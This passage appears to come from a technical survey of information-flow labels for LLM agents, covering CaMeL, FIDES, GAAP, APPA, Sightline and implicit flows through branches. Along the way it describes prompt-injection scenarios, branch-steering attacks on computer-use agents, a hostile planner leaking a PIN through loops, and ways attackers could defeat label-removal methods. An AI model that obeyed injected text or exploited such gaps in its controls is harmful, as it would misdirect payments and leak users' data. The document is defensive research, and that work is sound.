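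An attacker can get around this protection if the program endorses the attacker's text and then has a model turn it into code, because the code counts as trusted and its endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues propose adding a third mark, E, to every value that a program endorses. A wrapper function around `endorse` adds the mark and stops the program if the value already has one, and model-written code may use only the wrapper. This prevents one endorsement from enabling another, though they do not formally define or prove this property.

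### A choice among fixed options

Endorsement is less risky when the value can only be one of a few fixed options. Suppose an agent sorts each incoming email as "general", "billing", "complaint" or "other" and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category is untrusted because the quarantined model based it on the email. If the plan endorses only these four words, the sender can influence which one appears but can't add their own text.

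An attacker can convey at most log2(n) bits through a choice among n options, so a yes/no answer allows 1 bit and four categories allow 2. The limit applies to each endorsement separately, so ten yes/no answers allow up to 10 bits.

The list has to be fixed in advance, because an attacker who could add to it could convey anything. Garby and colleagues' function endorses the value first and then compares the endorsed copy with the list. Comparing the original first would make the next step depend on untrusted data, and the endorsement would then have no effect. If the copy matches an option, the function returns it. Otherwise it returns the original, which is still untrusted. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved the log2(n) bound for this function.

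FIDES handles small sets of options without a separate endorsement step. Costa and colleagues add the value's type to its label. They order types by how much information each can hold, from yes/no answers to fixed lists to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes/no answer where it would reject untrusted text. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether a value that passed this way was a harmless exception or a real leak. An explicit `endorse` makes each exception visible in the program.

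An attacker can still do a lot of harm with a few bits, and needs only one to decide whether an invoice is paid. The limit also does not apply to free text such as email addresses and account numbers, which plans often need to endorse. It could apply in Bob's case if the user's request listed the addresses of all sixteen project members. The planner model could write this list into the plan, and the notes could then affect only which of the sixteen is chosen, which conveys at most 4 bits. The document could no longer go to an outsider. Carol could still select her own address if she was on the list, and only the rule about readers would prevent this.

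### Why endorsement cannot leak secrets

`endorse` changes only the integrity part of a label. A secret password is still secret after endorsement, and a value labelled {U, S} becomes {S}. A rule that replaced the whole label, for example, could let a program release secrets by endorsing them. Garby and colleagues prove in their "insulated" theorem that this can't happen in LLMbda.

The theorem is about noninterference, which means that changing inputs an observer may not see never changes what the observer sees. For integrity, it means that untrusted inputs never change trusted results. Endorsement deliberately breaks this integrity property. The theorem therefore applies to an observer who ignores integrity and sees every value that its confidentiality label allows, trusted or not. Noninterference still holds for this observer, whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies and whatever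 the program endorses. Because a model's replies are random, the theorem is stated in terms of the probabilities of different outcomes. The only exception is that a secret may affect whether the program finishes.

In Bob's case, this means endorsing the address can't make the document readable to Carol. If she put her own address in the notes, the email now passes the integrity rule but still fails the confidentiality rule. The theorem does not protect against a payment to the wrong account, since that is a failure of integrity. It also assumes that developers have labelled the sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools.

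The same proof works with the two parts of the label swapped. A command that relabelled secret values as public could not make untrusted values trusted.

### Rules from developers and permissions from users

CaMeL, FIDES and Randori all use rules that developers write in advance. These rules apply from the first task and can cover both integrity and confidentiality, but developers have to write them for every tool. Microsoft suggests deriving some of them from descriptions that tools already provide. A tool that only reads data and does not contact outside systems could always run. A read-only tool that does contact them, such as a web search, could run only if its arguments are public, because they leave the system. Tools that can destroy data could always require the user's approval.

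Developers can't know whether a particular user minds giving an airline their date of birth, so Stanley and colleagues have GAAP collect permissions from the user. Its permission database starts out empty. Each entry allows or denies sharing one item of private data with one outside party. Before a tool call, GAAP determines which private items the arguments depend on and who would receive them. For an email, that includes the email provider as well as the recipient. If the database has no entry for a combination of item and recipient, GAAP prompts the user, for instance about whether the contents of a certain file may go to a certain address, and stores the answer. The user can also allow a disclosure "just once", without storing a permission, or revoke a permission later.

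A new user has to answer many questions, but Stanley and colleagues expect fewer as the database fills up. Repeating a task requires no new answers, because a permission applies to an item and a party, whichever tool the plan uses. This also makes permissions broad. A user who agrees to share their passport number with an airline for one check-in has allowed every later plan to send it to the same airline.

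GAAP has no integrity rules, so an injection that makes the agent cancel a meeting can succeed if it does not disclose private data. If Carol put her own address in the notes, GAAP would prompt the user to allow or deny sending the document there, and the user would have to notice that the address isn't Bob's. A developer's rule requiring a trusted recipient would block the email without relying on the user's attention. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects integrity.

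### Answers about labels can reveal secrets

Policies ask questions about labels, such as whether a value is trusted. The answer can reveal a secret if the label depends on one. Consider this line, in which `greeting` is a word that the planner model wrote, `web_text` comes from a public web page, and `test_result` is the result of a private medical test, either 0 or 1:

```python
x = [greeting, web_text][test_result]
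```

A value read from a list takes the label of its position, so `x` is secret in both cases. But its full label is {S} if the result is 0 and {U, S} if it is 1. A program that asked whether `x` was trusted and published the answer would therefore reveal the test result without publishing `x`.

The answer also needs a label. Giving it the same label as `x` would protect the secret, but the answer would be untrusted whenever `x` was, and a policy could not rely on it. Garby and colleagues instead give the answer the label named in the question. In LLMbda, "is `x` trusted?" means "may `x` flow to {S}?", because {S} is the most restrictive label without U. The answer gets the label {S}, so the program can't publish it. "Is `x` public?" means "may `x` flow to {U}?", and its answer gets the label {U}. Anyone may see that answer, but it is "no" for both test results, so it reveals nothing about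 them.

The method works for any label l. Anyone who may see the answer to "may `x` flow to l?" may also see every value whose label can flow to l. If they may see `x`, they learn nothing from its label that they aren't allowed to know. If they may not see `x`, its label can't flow to l, so the answer is always "no". An earlier design by Austin and Flanagan did not add l to the answer's label. According to Garby and colleagues, this omission is safe only in a system with two labels.

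A program that branches on a secret answer makes everything in the chosen branch secret too. To avoid this, LLMbda policies can use `assert`, which stops the program if the test fails and otherwise continues without changing any labels. But anyone who notices that the program has stopped learns the answer. When GAAP refuses a tool call, by contrast, the call returns an error with its own label and the plan continues. Stanley and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore can't observe the refusal.

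## False and missing dependencies

Every policy relies on labels that the interpreter recorded earlier, and those labels can be wrong. A false dependency is a recorded input that could not have changed the result, and it makes policies block safe calls. If the interpreter leaves out an input that could have changed the result, the record has a missing dependency, which lets through calls that a policy should block.

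If a program computes a result r from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then r depends semantically on xᵢ when changing xᵢ alone can change r for some choice of the other inputs. The interpreter records syntactic dependencies, which are the inputs that took part in the operations, whether or not they could affect the result. Tracking is sound if the record includes every semantic dependency, and it becomes more precise as the number of false dependencies, those that are recorded but not semantic, falls.

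The words "for some choice of the other inputs" matter because inputs can mask one another. If `a` and `b` are both true, `a or b` stays true when only one changes. Someone who changed one input at a time would conclude that the result depends on neither.

Noninterference is the semantic condition for soundness, and Garby and colleagues prove it for LLMbda programs that do not use endorsement. It does not guarantee precision. An interpreter that labelled every value {U, S} would also satisfy noninterference, but any useful policy would then block almost everything.

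For a language with unrestricted loops, no algorithm can find the exact dependencies of every program. Even checking the five-line plan's dependencies directly would mean running it on every possible version of the notes. Interpreters therefore use rules based only on each operation's inputs, and designers accept false dependencies to avoid missing ones.

### Five small cases

The result of `x - x` is zero for any whole number `x`, so the label it takes from `x` is a false dependency, as with `amount * 0`. A designer could add a special rule for subtracting a variable from itself, but it would not help with `x - y` when `y` is a copy of `x`. In LLMbda, one general rule covers the built-in operations and joins every label anywhere inside the operands. To give an operation a more precise label, a designer has to make it a separate construct with its own rule.

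Whether the length of a secret string reveals anything depends on which values the string can take. Suppose `diagnosis` can only be "positive" or "negative". Both words have eight letters, so `len(diagnosis)` is always 8 and reveals nothing. If "inconclusive" is also possible, the length can be 12, and the dependency is real. The interpreter can't distinguish these cases, because the program is the same in both and the interpreter has no information about the set of possible inputs. Even a real dependency may not matter much. The length of a long report reveals very little of its text, but labels don't record how much a value reveals.

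An email might be stored as a record with an untrusted body and a `folder` field that names the folder the user chose. If the whole record has a single label, `email.folder` is treated as depending on the body, even though changing the body can't change it. Labeling each field separately avoids this false dependency.

A list with one untrusted element can produce both kinds of error. Suppose `prices` is `[30, 10, web_price]`, where only `web_price` comes from an untrusted page. The list has three elements whatever the page contains, but LLMbda computes lengths with its general rule, so the number 3 gets the label of the untrusted price. This is a false dependency. Sorting can cause a missing dependency. If `web_price` is 20, then `sorted(prices)[0]` is 10, which comes from a trusted source. But if `web_price` were 5, the result would be 5, so the smallest price depends on all three elements.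 An interpreter that let each number keep its own label during sorting would miss this dependency. To track it, the interpreter has to give every element of the sorted list the join of all three labels.

When a plan looks up `phone_book[name]` with a name from an untrusted email, the result takes the name's label. This is a false dependency only if every possible name leads to the same number. Writing to a dictionary is harder to track correctly. The line `replied[sender] = True` stores a trusted value under an untrusted key, so the set of keys now depends on the email, but the label on `True` does not show this. If the plan later loops over the keys or tests whether an address is present, the result will lack a label unless the interpreter has also labelled the keys or the dictionary itself.

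### Labels on fields or on whole objects

Suppose a plan loads five contact records with four fields each, and one field in every record came from an email. With one label per record, the interpreter stores 5 labels and treats all 20 values as untrusted, 15 of them wrongly. With labels on the fields as well, it stores 25 labels and treats only 5 values as untrusted. Finer labels reduce refusals but require correct rules for every operation that builds, merges or rearranges records, and an error in any of those rules can drop a label.

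The extra precision is lost when the parts are combined. `f"Write to {contact.name}"` gets the label of the name, while `f"Write to this contact: {contact}"` gets the labels of all four fields. How often a policy refuses a safe call therefore depends partly on how the planner model phrases its prompts.

Girrens and Wang join the labels of all the arguments to a tool and check the result against a single policy rule for that tool. This is simple, but a rule strict enough to protect an email's recipient also blocks an email whose body quotes a web page. Separate rules for each argument, like those in Randori, avoid this.

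### Label creep

Because results inherit the labels of their inputs, restrictions accumulate as a program runs. This is known as label creep. Suppose that 10% of a plan's sources are untrusted and that each value combines k sources picked at random. A value is trusted only if all its sources are, which has a probability of 0.9ᵏ:

| Sources combined | Values still trusted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
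| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 19% |
| 32 | 3% |

Lists of permitted readers can shrink even faster. If each document is open to a random half of ten colleagues, a summary of four documents is open to fewer than one of them on average.

A summary of 32 sources may really depend on each of them, so all of its labels may be correct. False dependencies make labels accumulate faster, because an unnecessary label on one value spreads to everything computed from it.

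The effect is strongest in an agent that keeps one label for the whole session. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and proves that its label can become more restrictive only a limited number of times. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, for example, the limit is eleven. The paper also proves that if a call fails because the label is too restrictive, reading more data cannot make it pass. The agent then needs an approval for that call or a trusted step that cleans or relabels the data.

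A plan suffers less, but it often puts many values into a single prompt, which brings all their labels together again.

### Calls to a model

An answer from the quarantined model inherits the labels of everything in its prompt. Few of these dependencies are false under the semantic definition, because whoever wrote a passage in the prompt could have changed the answer by writing an injection there instead. The rule therefore gives a nearly exact record of who could have influenced the answer.

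Dependency tracking is less exact as a record of what a particular answer used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt templates from open-source applications, which a program fills in with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. It counted a value as reaching the answer if the answer visibly reflected it, for instance by summarising it or giving a decision that followed from it. Between 12% and 14% of the values did not reach the answer, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request.

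The share could be different in real agents, because Xu and colleagues had a model suggest plausible values from the surrounding code instead of running the applications. Three other models judged which values had reached the answer.

### Labelling only the inputs that mattered

Several proposals keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, built two versions of this idea. One adds retrieved text to the prompt, and the other uses a language model that bases its predictions partly on similar stored passages. In over 85% of cases, their method gave a more permissive label than a baseline that asks a model to predict the label of its output.

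According to Costa and colleagues, this approach first identifies the influential messages and then generates the answer again from those messages alone. This protects against mistakes in the first step, because the model can't repeat anything from a message it didn't receive. Discarded messages can still affect which messages the system keeps, so an attacker might try to use one to get a useful message dropped.

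Other methods keep the original answer and remove labels from it afterwards. They miss a dependency if they remove the label for text that the answer used. One way to choose which labels to remove is to delete a passage from the prompt and check whether the answer becomes less likely. This fails when the same content appears more than once, because the remaining copies still support the answer, just as `a or b` stays true when only one of two true inputs is changed. Xu and colleagues found that such a method ranked a passage the answer had used above an unrelated one in 93–97% of comparisons when the content appeared once, but in only 54–69% after they inserted two more copies. Guessing would give 50%. An attacker could exploit this by sending the same email three times.

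*GIF* measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of a passage. In one example, an address in the prompt has no effect on the output, and GIF correctly assigns it zero influence, while a measure based on the model's last layer assigns it 9%. GIF addresses overtainting mainly by showing when no information flowed from a passage to the output.

But GIF's guarantee covers only tiny changes, and Xu and colleagues prove that a passage can decide the output even if tiny changes to it have almost no effect. This happens when the model is nearly certain, because sensitivity shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the word it chose. A model that answers "approve" with 99.99% probability barely reacts to a slight change in an invoice, although a different invoice might have made it answer "reject". Near-certainty is common. In one in five outputs,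 Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability for other words.

Sightline instead uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it produces the next word. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Xu and colleagues prove that a passage that receives no attention can't affect the output, at least for small changes. In practice, models give some attention to everything, including text they don't use. Text that receives very little attention can also affect the output. In an example that Xu and colleagues construct, changing a passage that receives about two billionths of the attention would reverse the output. Sightline therefore uses a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to distinguish text that the model used from text that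 it only read.

The classifier can also be wrong, so Xu and colleagues limit its errors statistically. Suppose they have 999 groups of applications and from each group pick one value that did reach the answer. To miss at most 1% of such values, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and remove labels only from values that score below it. If a new value that reached the answer comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

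With this setting, Sightline removed 44–66% of the false labels on four models, compared with 22–38% for the best competing method on each. Only about one label in eight was false to begin with, so Sightline removed roughly 5–9% of all labels. It also reported all 476 dependencies in a separate test where the answer contained a unique value planted in the prompt, which made the dependency certain. When used in an agent, Sightline removed about half of the false labels, and an integrity policy still blocked every attack.

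Statistical labels don't guarantee that every dependency is tracked. The 1% miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can send messages that don't. If they can try many phrasings, they need only one that scores below the threshold, as with detectors that catch 99% of injections. Errors also accumulate along a plan. If a value passes through ten model calls and each has an independent 1% chance of losing its label, the label will be lost about 10% of the time. Statistical labels are therefore easier to justify against accidental leaks than against an attacker looking for calls where they fail.

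### The string fault in CaMeL

Missing dependencies can also come from ordinary programming errors. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treats untrusted values as trusted once a plan has inserted them into a string literal. In the plan for Bob, the planner model could reasonably write the last line like this:

```python
send_email(to=f"Bob <{address}>", attachment=document)
```

The recipient is a new string that contains the address from the notes. Its correct label is {U, S}, but with this fault it counts as trusted, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient would accept Carol's address. Carol doesn't need to know about the fault or influence the plan, because planner models routinely use formatted strings.

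The short interpreter shown earlier could acquire a similar fault through one wrong line. Given a further case for the parts in braces, its rule for formatted strings might be:

```python
if isinstance(node, ast.JoinedStr):      # a formatted string
    parts = [evaluate(part, variables) for part in node.values]
    text = "".join(str(value) for value, label in parts)
    return text, set()                   # wrong: drops every label
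```

The function returns the right text, so the plan works normally and a test that checks only the function's output would pass. The last line should return the union of the labels in `parts`. Garby and colleagues do not describe the code that causes CaMeL's fault, so it may differ from this example.

They write that the unexpected rules they found in CaMeL "could be regarded as bugs". The wording is cautious because CaMeL's rules exist only as code, so a reviewer has to work out the intended rule before noticing that the code breaks it. If the rule is written down, such as "a formatted string takes the join of its parts", the reviewer can check the code against it. A proof is more thorough because it has to cover every construct and fails at any that drops a label.

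Benchmarks are a poor substitute for this kind of check. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on, every attack in the completed runs failed despite the faulty rule, apparently because no test depended on that rule in a way that would let an attack through.

### What tools do outside the plan

Even with correct rules for every construct, the interpreter can get dependencies wrong when a plan calls a tool, because it knows the tool's behaviour only from its annotations. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a single tool, `share_legal_packet`, that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. The ledger never appears as a value in the plan, so a check on the arguments finds nothing secret and allows the call.

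APPA requires each tool to declare what data it will bring in, and adds that data's label before checking the recipient. Here, it blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything. But if the declaration omits the ledger, the check passes. APPA checks the data again when the tool returns it, which protects later steps but is too late to stop the email.

Some tools release information without sending any text. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which someone shares a page that mixes real and invented facts about a person and asks that person's agent to clean it up. The entries that the agent refuses to delete reveal which facts are real. Labelling deletion only as destructive would miss this leak, because everyone with access to the page can see the result. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was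 34.7% with a defence that relied on the model to recognise privacy violations, and zero with Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, which checks every call that writes or shares data. They assume, however, that the tools work as intended.

An annotation can list too much or too little. If the annotation for an airline's tool lists passport numbers that the tool never returns, every reply gets a label it doesn't need. If the airline starts to include dates of birth and nobody updates the annotation, those dates enter the plan without a label. Stanley and colleagues propose a shared library of annotations written by volunteers, and consider it trustworthy because anyone can inspect it, as with the encryption library OpenSSL. Public inspection helps, but it can be slow. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years.

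Many tools will have no annotation. Treating their output as trusted creates missing dependencies, while treating it as untrusted and secret speeds up label creep. APPA instead marks the output as "unknown" and lets the plan keep using it. APPA runs a conversion step only when a policy depends on whether a value is trusted or who may read it. Developers must have approved the step for that source, and it assigns a label within limits they set in advance. If no such step exists, APPA refuses the call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any check that passes this way would also have passed with complete annotations, provided the conversion steps never assign an overly permissive label. Someone still has to decide how far to trust a source, but only if its data reaches a check.

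## Dependencies that pass through branches and loops

The rules so far give each result the labels of the values that went into computing it. A program can also pass on information without computing anything from it. In both of these fragments, `secret` is either true or false:

```python
# first fragment
copy = secret

# second fragment
if secret:
    copy = True
else:
    copy = False
```

*Implicit Flows* (King, Hicks and colleagues, 2008) uses a similar pair of fragments to explain the two kinds of dependency. The first has an explicit flow, because the program computes `copy` from `secret`. The second has an implicit flow, because `secret` only decides which assignment runs. `copy` ends up equal to `secret` in both. But in the second it receives one of two literals, and literals have the lowest label, so an interpreter that follows only explicit flows would treat `copy` as public.

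### Three plans with an untrusted decision

In the next three plans, the planner model takes every argument of the final call from the user's request. The email that the plan reads could come from anyone.

In the first plan, the user wants the agent to pay the rent if the latest email says that it is due:

```python
email = get_latest_email()
due = ask_quarantined("Is the rent due? Answer yes or no.", email)
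if due == "yes":
    send_money(to="landlord", amount=900)
```

The recipient and the amount are both trusted, so a rule that checks only arguments allows the payment, even though whoever wrote the email decided that it would happen.

In the second plan, the email determines which of two colleagues receives a report:

```python
email = get_latest_email()
topic = ask_quarantined("Is this about sales or support?", email)
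if topic == "sales":
    recipient = "dana@example.com"
else:
    recipient = "omar@example.com"
send_email(to=recipient, attachment=report)
```

Both addresses are literals, so `recipient` counts as trusted whichever one the plan picks.

The third plan orders a box of paper for each request in the email:

```python
email = get_latest_email()
requests = ask_quarantined("List the requests for printer paper.", email)
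for request in requests:
    order_paper(boxes=1)
```

The argument is always the literal 1. A sender who lists 500 requests still gets 500 boxes delivered.

### The program-counter label

An interpreter can track these dependencies with a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels of all conditions that led to the current statement. LLMbda also applies this label to endorsements. The label starts as { }. When the plan reaches a branch, the interpreter evaluates the condition and joins the condition's label to the program-counter label. It then adds the program-counter label to every value the plan assigns inside the branch, and to the arguments and result of every tool call there. When the two paths meet again, the interpreter restores the earlier label.

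In the short Python interpreter, this takes one extra parameter, `pc`:

```python
def run_if(node, variables, pc):
    test, test_label = evaluate(node.test, variables)
    inner_pc = pc | test_label
    chosen = node.body if test else node.orelse
    for statement in chosen:
        run(statement, variables, inner_pc)

def run_assign(node, variables, pc):
    value, label = evaluate(node.value, variables)
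    variables[node.targets[0].id] = (value, label | pc)
```

`run_if` uses the larger label only for the statements inside the branch. When `run_if` returns, the interpreter continues with the old `pc`. The same rule handles nested branches. If a plan tests an untrusted value and then a secret one inside that branch, the innermost statements run under {U, S}.

The table traces the plan with two recipients for an email about sales. It covers only integrity and assumes that `send_email` requires a trusted recipient.

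| Statement | Program-counter label | Label with data only | Label with branches included |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email = get_latest_email()` | { } | {U} | {U} |
| `topic = ask_quarantined(..., email)` | { } | {U} | {U} |
| `recipient = "dana@example.com"` | {U} | { } | {U} |
| `send_email(to=recipient, ...)` | { } | { }, so the call runs | {U}, so the policy refuses |

The program-counter label is back to { } by the last line, because the plan sends an email whatever the topic is. The policy still blocks the call, because `recipient` got its U inside the branch and kept it after the branch ended.

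In the rent plan, the call is inside the branch. The interpreter adds the label U to both literals before the policy checks them, and the policy blocks the payment. A tool without arguments, such as `empty_trash()`, has no argument to carry the label, so its policy has to check the program-counter label directly.

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), CaMeL has a stricter mode of this kind, called STRICT, which labels control dependencies as well as data. The paper also models CaMeL-style labels that follow only data, and uses a branching plan to show that they are not enough for every plan. Garby and colleagues give an example of a branch on a secret, in which an injected instruction tries to make the agent email the attacker "rich!" if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The text of the email is harmless, but its arrival would reveal something about the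 balance. CaMeL refuses the call because it would run under a secret program-counter label.

### Where the paths meet again

If the interpreter drops a condition's label too early, it misses dependencies. If it drops the label too late, it adds false ones to the rest of the plan. For a simple `if`, the right place is the first statement after the branches, but an early exit moves it:

```python
if topic == "spam":
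    return
send_email(to="dana@example.com", attachment=report)
```

The last line is outside the `if`, but whether it runs still depends on the email's topic. An interpreter that used indentation to determine which lines depend on a branch would miss this dependency.

In general, the condition's label applies from the branch up to its nearest post-dominator, which is the first point that every path from the branch to the end of the plan passes through. In this example, one path skips `send_email`, so the nearest post-dominator is the end of the plan, and the call gets the condition's label. Exceptions, such as the one that `int(text)` can raise, have the same effect as an early `return`. CaMeL's ban on unrestricted `break` statements removes one source of such exits.

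GAAP, the system that tracks private data items by name, needs the general rule because its plans are numbered instructions that can jump forwards or backwards. Stanley and colleagues explain that GAAP builds a graph of the instructions and finds each branch's nearest post-dominator. It then labels the inputs and outputs of every instruction on any path between the branch and that post-dominator.

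A `for` loop checks on each pass whether any elements remain, so everything inside it depends on the list's length. In the plan that orders paper, the label of `requests` therefore applies to every order. The label no longer applies to statements after the loop, but a counter that the loop increased keeps it. GAAP also labels all instructions in a loop this way.

A label added at an assignment records only assignments that run. When the plan skips a branch, a variable that the branch would have changed keeps its old label, even though its unchanged value also reveals the condition's result. Tracking this dependency requires further rules.

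### The case for following only data

Some designers accept implicit flows. They argue that the user's request and the planner model are trustworthy, so no branch was written to get data past the labels. They also argue that the planner model wrote the branches before the agent read any hostile text, so an attacker can't add one, and that an attacker who controls a condition gains only a limited choice among actions already in the plan.

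Peters-Gill and colleagues extend CaMeL to several cooperating agents. In their example, an agent chooses which of two prepared queries to send to another agent, depending on what a tool returned. They call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity, since untrusted data can select an existing path but not create a new one.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* describes a case where the choice is clearly harmless. A model reads each file separately and decides whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into answering yes, but the attacker could get the same result by supplying a real invoice. In the rent plan, the sender has no legitimate way to get the same result, because a stranger has no right to decide when the user pays the rent.

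Costa and colleagues leave implicit flows out of the confidentiality guarantee for FIDES. They prove a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. To check a run for explicit secrecy, one writes down the commands that it executed, leaves out the branching, and asks whether the remaining straight-line program leaks anything. Suppose a program sets `x` to 1 if a secret is true and to 2 otherwise, and then publishes `x`. A run with a true secret leaves this program:

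```python
x = 1
publish(x)
```

The secret does not appear in it, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. Anyone who sees the published number nevertheless learns the secret.

In symbols, let g be the function that one particular path applies to the stored data, and write d₁ =ʟ d₂ if two sets of data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that whenever data d₁ leads to that path,

d₁ =ʟ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

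for every d₂. The definition applies the same g to both sets of data, even if d₂ would have sent the program down another path. Noninterference compares the runs that actually happen, so it also covers what an observer can infer from the path.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from it. They consider noninterference too restrictive because, in their setting, it would essentially forbid every call with public effects after any call that may read secrets. They also point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, enforce only explicit secrecy.

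The objection is more convincing for an agent loop, where every later call may depend on the secret, than for a plan, where the influence of a condition ends at the post-dominator. A plan can branch on a secret and afterwards make a public call that does not depend on the secret. LLMbda allows this and still satisfies noninterference.

FIDES records some control dependencies, because each tool call inherits the label of the conversation in which the model chose it. A rule for consequential actions can therefore block a call chosen in an untrusted conversation, even when every argument is trusted. This makes the omission of other control dependencies matter less for integrity than the phrase "explicit secrecy" might suggest.

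### A planner that may be hostile

The first premise fails if an attacker can influence the plan. Stanley and colleagues assume an adversary who sees everything the model receives and controls everything it produces, including the plan. This assumption covers poisoned models, malicious model providers, prompts that contain an attack, and models that make a damaging mistake with no attacker involved.

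Under this threat model, following only data offers little protection. A hostile planner could copy a secret PIN like this:

```python
copy = ""
for character in pin:
    for digit in "0123456789":
        if character == digit:
            copy = copy + digit
```

The program builds `copy` entirely from literals, so an interpreter that ignores branches gives it the empty label { }. Yet `copy` contains the whole PIN, and the plan could email it to anyone. A program-counter label marks `copy` as secret at every assignment inside the loop. GAAP tracks control dependencies for this reason, and its guarantee does not depend on who wrote the plan.

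An honest planner model can write similar code for ordinary reasons. It might compare an address from an email with each entry in the user's contacts and keep the entry that matches. The result is a trusted address, but which address it is depends on an untrusted email. Losing the label does limited harm here because the address is in the contacts.

Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that hostile code is more likely than honest code to pass information through branches. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, ran 56 programs with known security problems under several kinds of tracking. Following data alone detected every known problem in the server-side programs, whose programmers had only made mistakes, but it was not enough for some browser scripts that identify visitors or work out which sites they have visited.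 Those scripts passed information through branches, partly because browsers already block more direct ways to read it.

The study does not show that honest code rarely leaks through branches. Staicu and colleagues chose programs with flaws that other researchers had already found, and such a collection is less likely to include flaws that only a tracker of implicit flows would reveal. They do not claim that the sample is representative.

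### Choosing among branches written in advance

The second premise can be true and still give little security. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model design to computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner model can't know what will appear on the screen, so it writes branches for many possibilities, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can then disguise a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it while following the original plan, in which every step is authorised.

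A plan with branches for more situations also gives an attacker more paths to choose from. The planner model can't avoid this by reasoning more about the user's request, because the plan needs the extra branches to work on unfamiliar screens.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) treats this kind of attack as a violation of data-flow integrity, which it defines to mean that untrusted data must not influence which authorised branch runs or set an action's security-critical parameters. Peters-Gill and colleagues would accept the same run, because their definition of control-flow integrity requires only that the agent stay within the plan. The disagreement is over what the user authorised. Steering does no harm if the user approved each action unconditionally, but if they approved an action only when a condition is really true, an attacker who fakes the condition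 makes the agent do something the user did not approve.

The paper's system, COBRA, limits the damage by checking what each branch does. When a developer has supplied an approved map of a website, a proxy checks the address and contents of each request against the constraints for the current branch. This can stop a branch from contacting the wrong part of the site. The proxy can't verify that the branch's condition was true, so it would still allow a harmful action that satisfies the constraints.

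### How much an attacker can choose

The third premise is that the choice is limited. A single yes/no condition conveys one bit, but a loop can repeat the choice many times. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a file. The planner model has not read the file, so it writes a plan that dispatches each instruction to a tool:

```python
file = read_file("todo.txt")
steps = ask_quarantined("Turn these instructions into a list of steps.", file)
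for step in steps:
    if step == "back up":
        upload_backup(to="archive")
    elif step == "empty trash":
        empty_trash()
    elif step == "cancel meeting":
        cancel_next_meeting()
```

Such a plan partly solves the problem with to-do lists, because the planner model can write a branch for each tool without knowing which ones the list will require. But the loop acts as a small interpreter for whatever the file contains, so anyone who can edit the file can choose which tools run, in what order and how often.

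With three tools and n steps, there are 3ⁿ possible sequences, or about 1.6 bits of choice per step. Twenty steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences, and the total has no fixed limit if the attacker also controls the length of the list. The planner model still wrote every call, so the plan satisfies control-flow integrity. An interpreter that tracks only data flow detects no problem, because none of the calls has an untrusted argument.

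Stanley and colleagues print a plan for a user who asks the agent to email a file to Alice and, if the email goes through, to complete the task in the file. The plan sends the file, has a quarantined model judge whether the email succeeded, and branches on the answer. On success, it passes the file's contents to the planner model, which writes a new plan to complete the task. The branch conveys only one bit, but whoever wrote the file can then influence code that did not exist when the first plan started. The bound on the attacker's choice applied only to the original plan. GAAP therefore puts the file's label on every call in the new plan.

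Secrets raise a similar problem, because an attacker can combine small leaks. King and colleagues describe a function that reports whether a secret number exceeds one the attacker supplies. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but repeated calls can reveal the whole secret. By halving the remaining range each time, an attacker could find a bank balance between zero and one million in 20 calls. King and colleagues add that some encryption software has leaked private keys by reporting the stage at which decryption failed.

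Designers could measure how much information the choice of branch reveals instead of assuming that it is small. In *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, McCamant and Ernst treat a program's run as a network of pipes and calculate how many bits could have passed from the secret inputs to the public outputs, including through branches. The result applies only to the observed runs, so a low figure for one input does not guarantee a low figure for another.

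### The cost of including branches

Tracking dependencies through branches marks more values as untrusted or secret, and some of the added dependencies are false. If both branches set `x` to 1, `x` does not depend on the condition, but the program-counter label still adds that dependency.

King and colleagues measured how common false alarms are when a tool checks code without running it. They analysed three login methods and three cryptographic routines in Java. These programs handle passwords and keys, so they were a good place to look for real implicit flows.

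| Source of the alarm | Alarms | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0% |
| Ordinary conditions | 25 | 30% |
| Possible exceptions | 845 | 85% |

Implicit flows accounted for 145 of the 162 real leaks, so a tool that followed only data would have missed 89% of the leaks. Implicit flows also produced all 725 false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from errors that could not happen, such as using an object before it exists when the program always creates it first. The checking tool could not prove that these errors were impossible, so it treated each possible crash as a branch.

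An interpreter that tracks dependencies in plans should produce fewer such alarms, because it works with actual values and doesn't have to allow for impossible crashes. A language with few ways to raise exceptions would help too. The 30% figure for ordinary conditions is therefore a better guide to plans than the 85% figure, but it is based on only 25 alarms.

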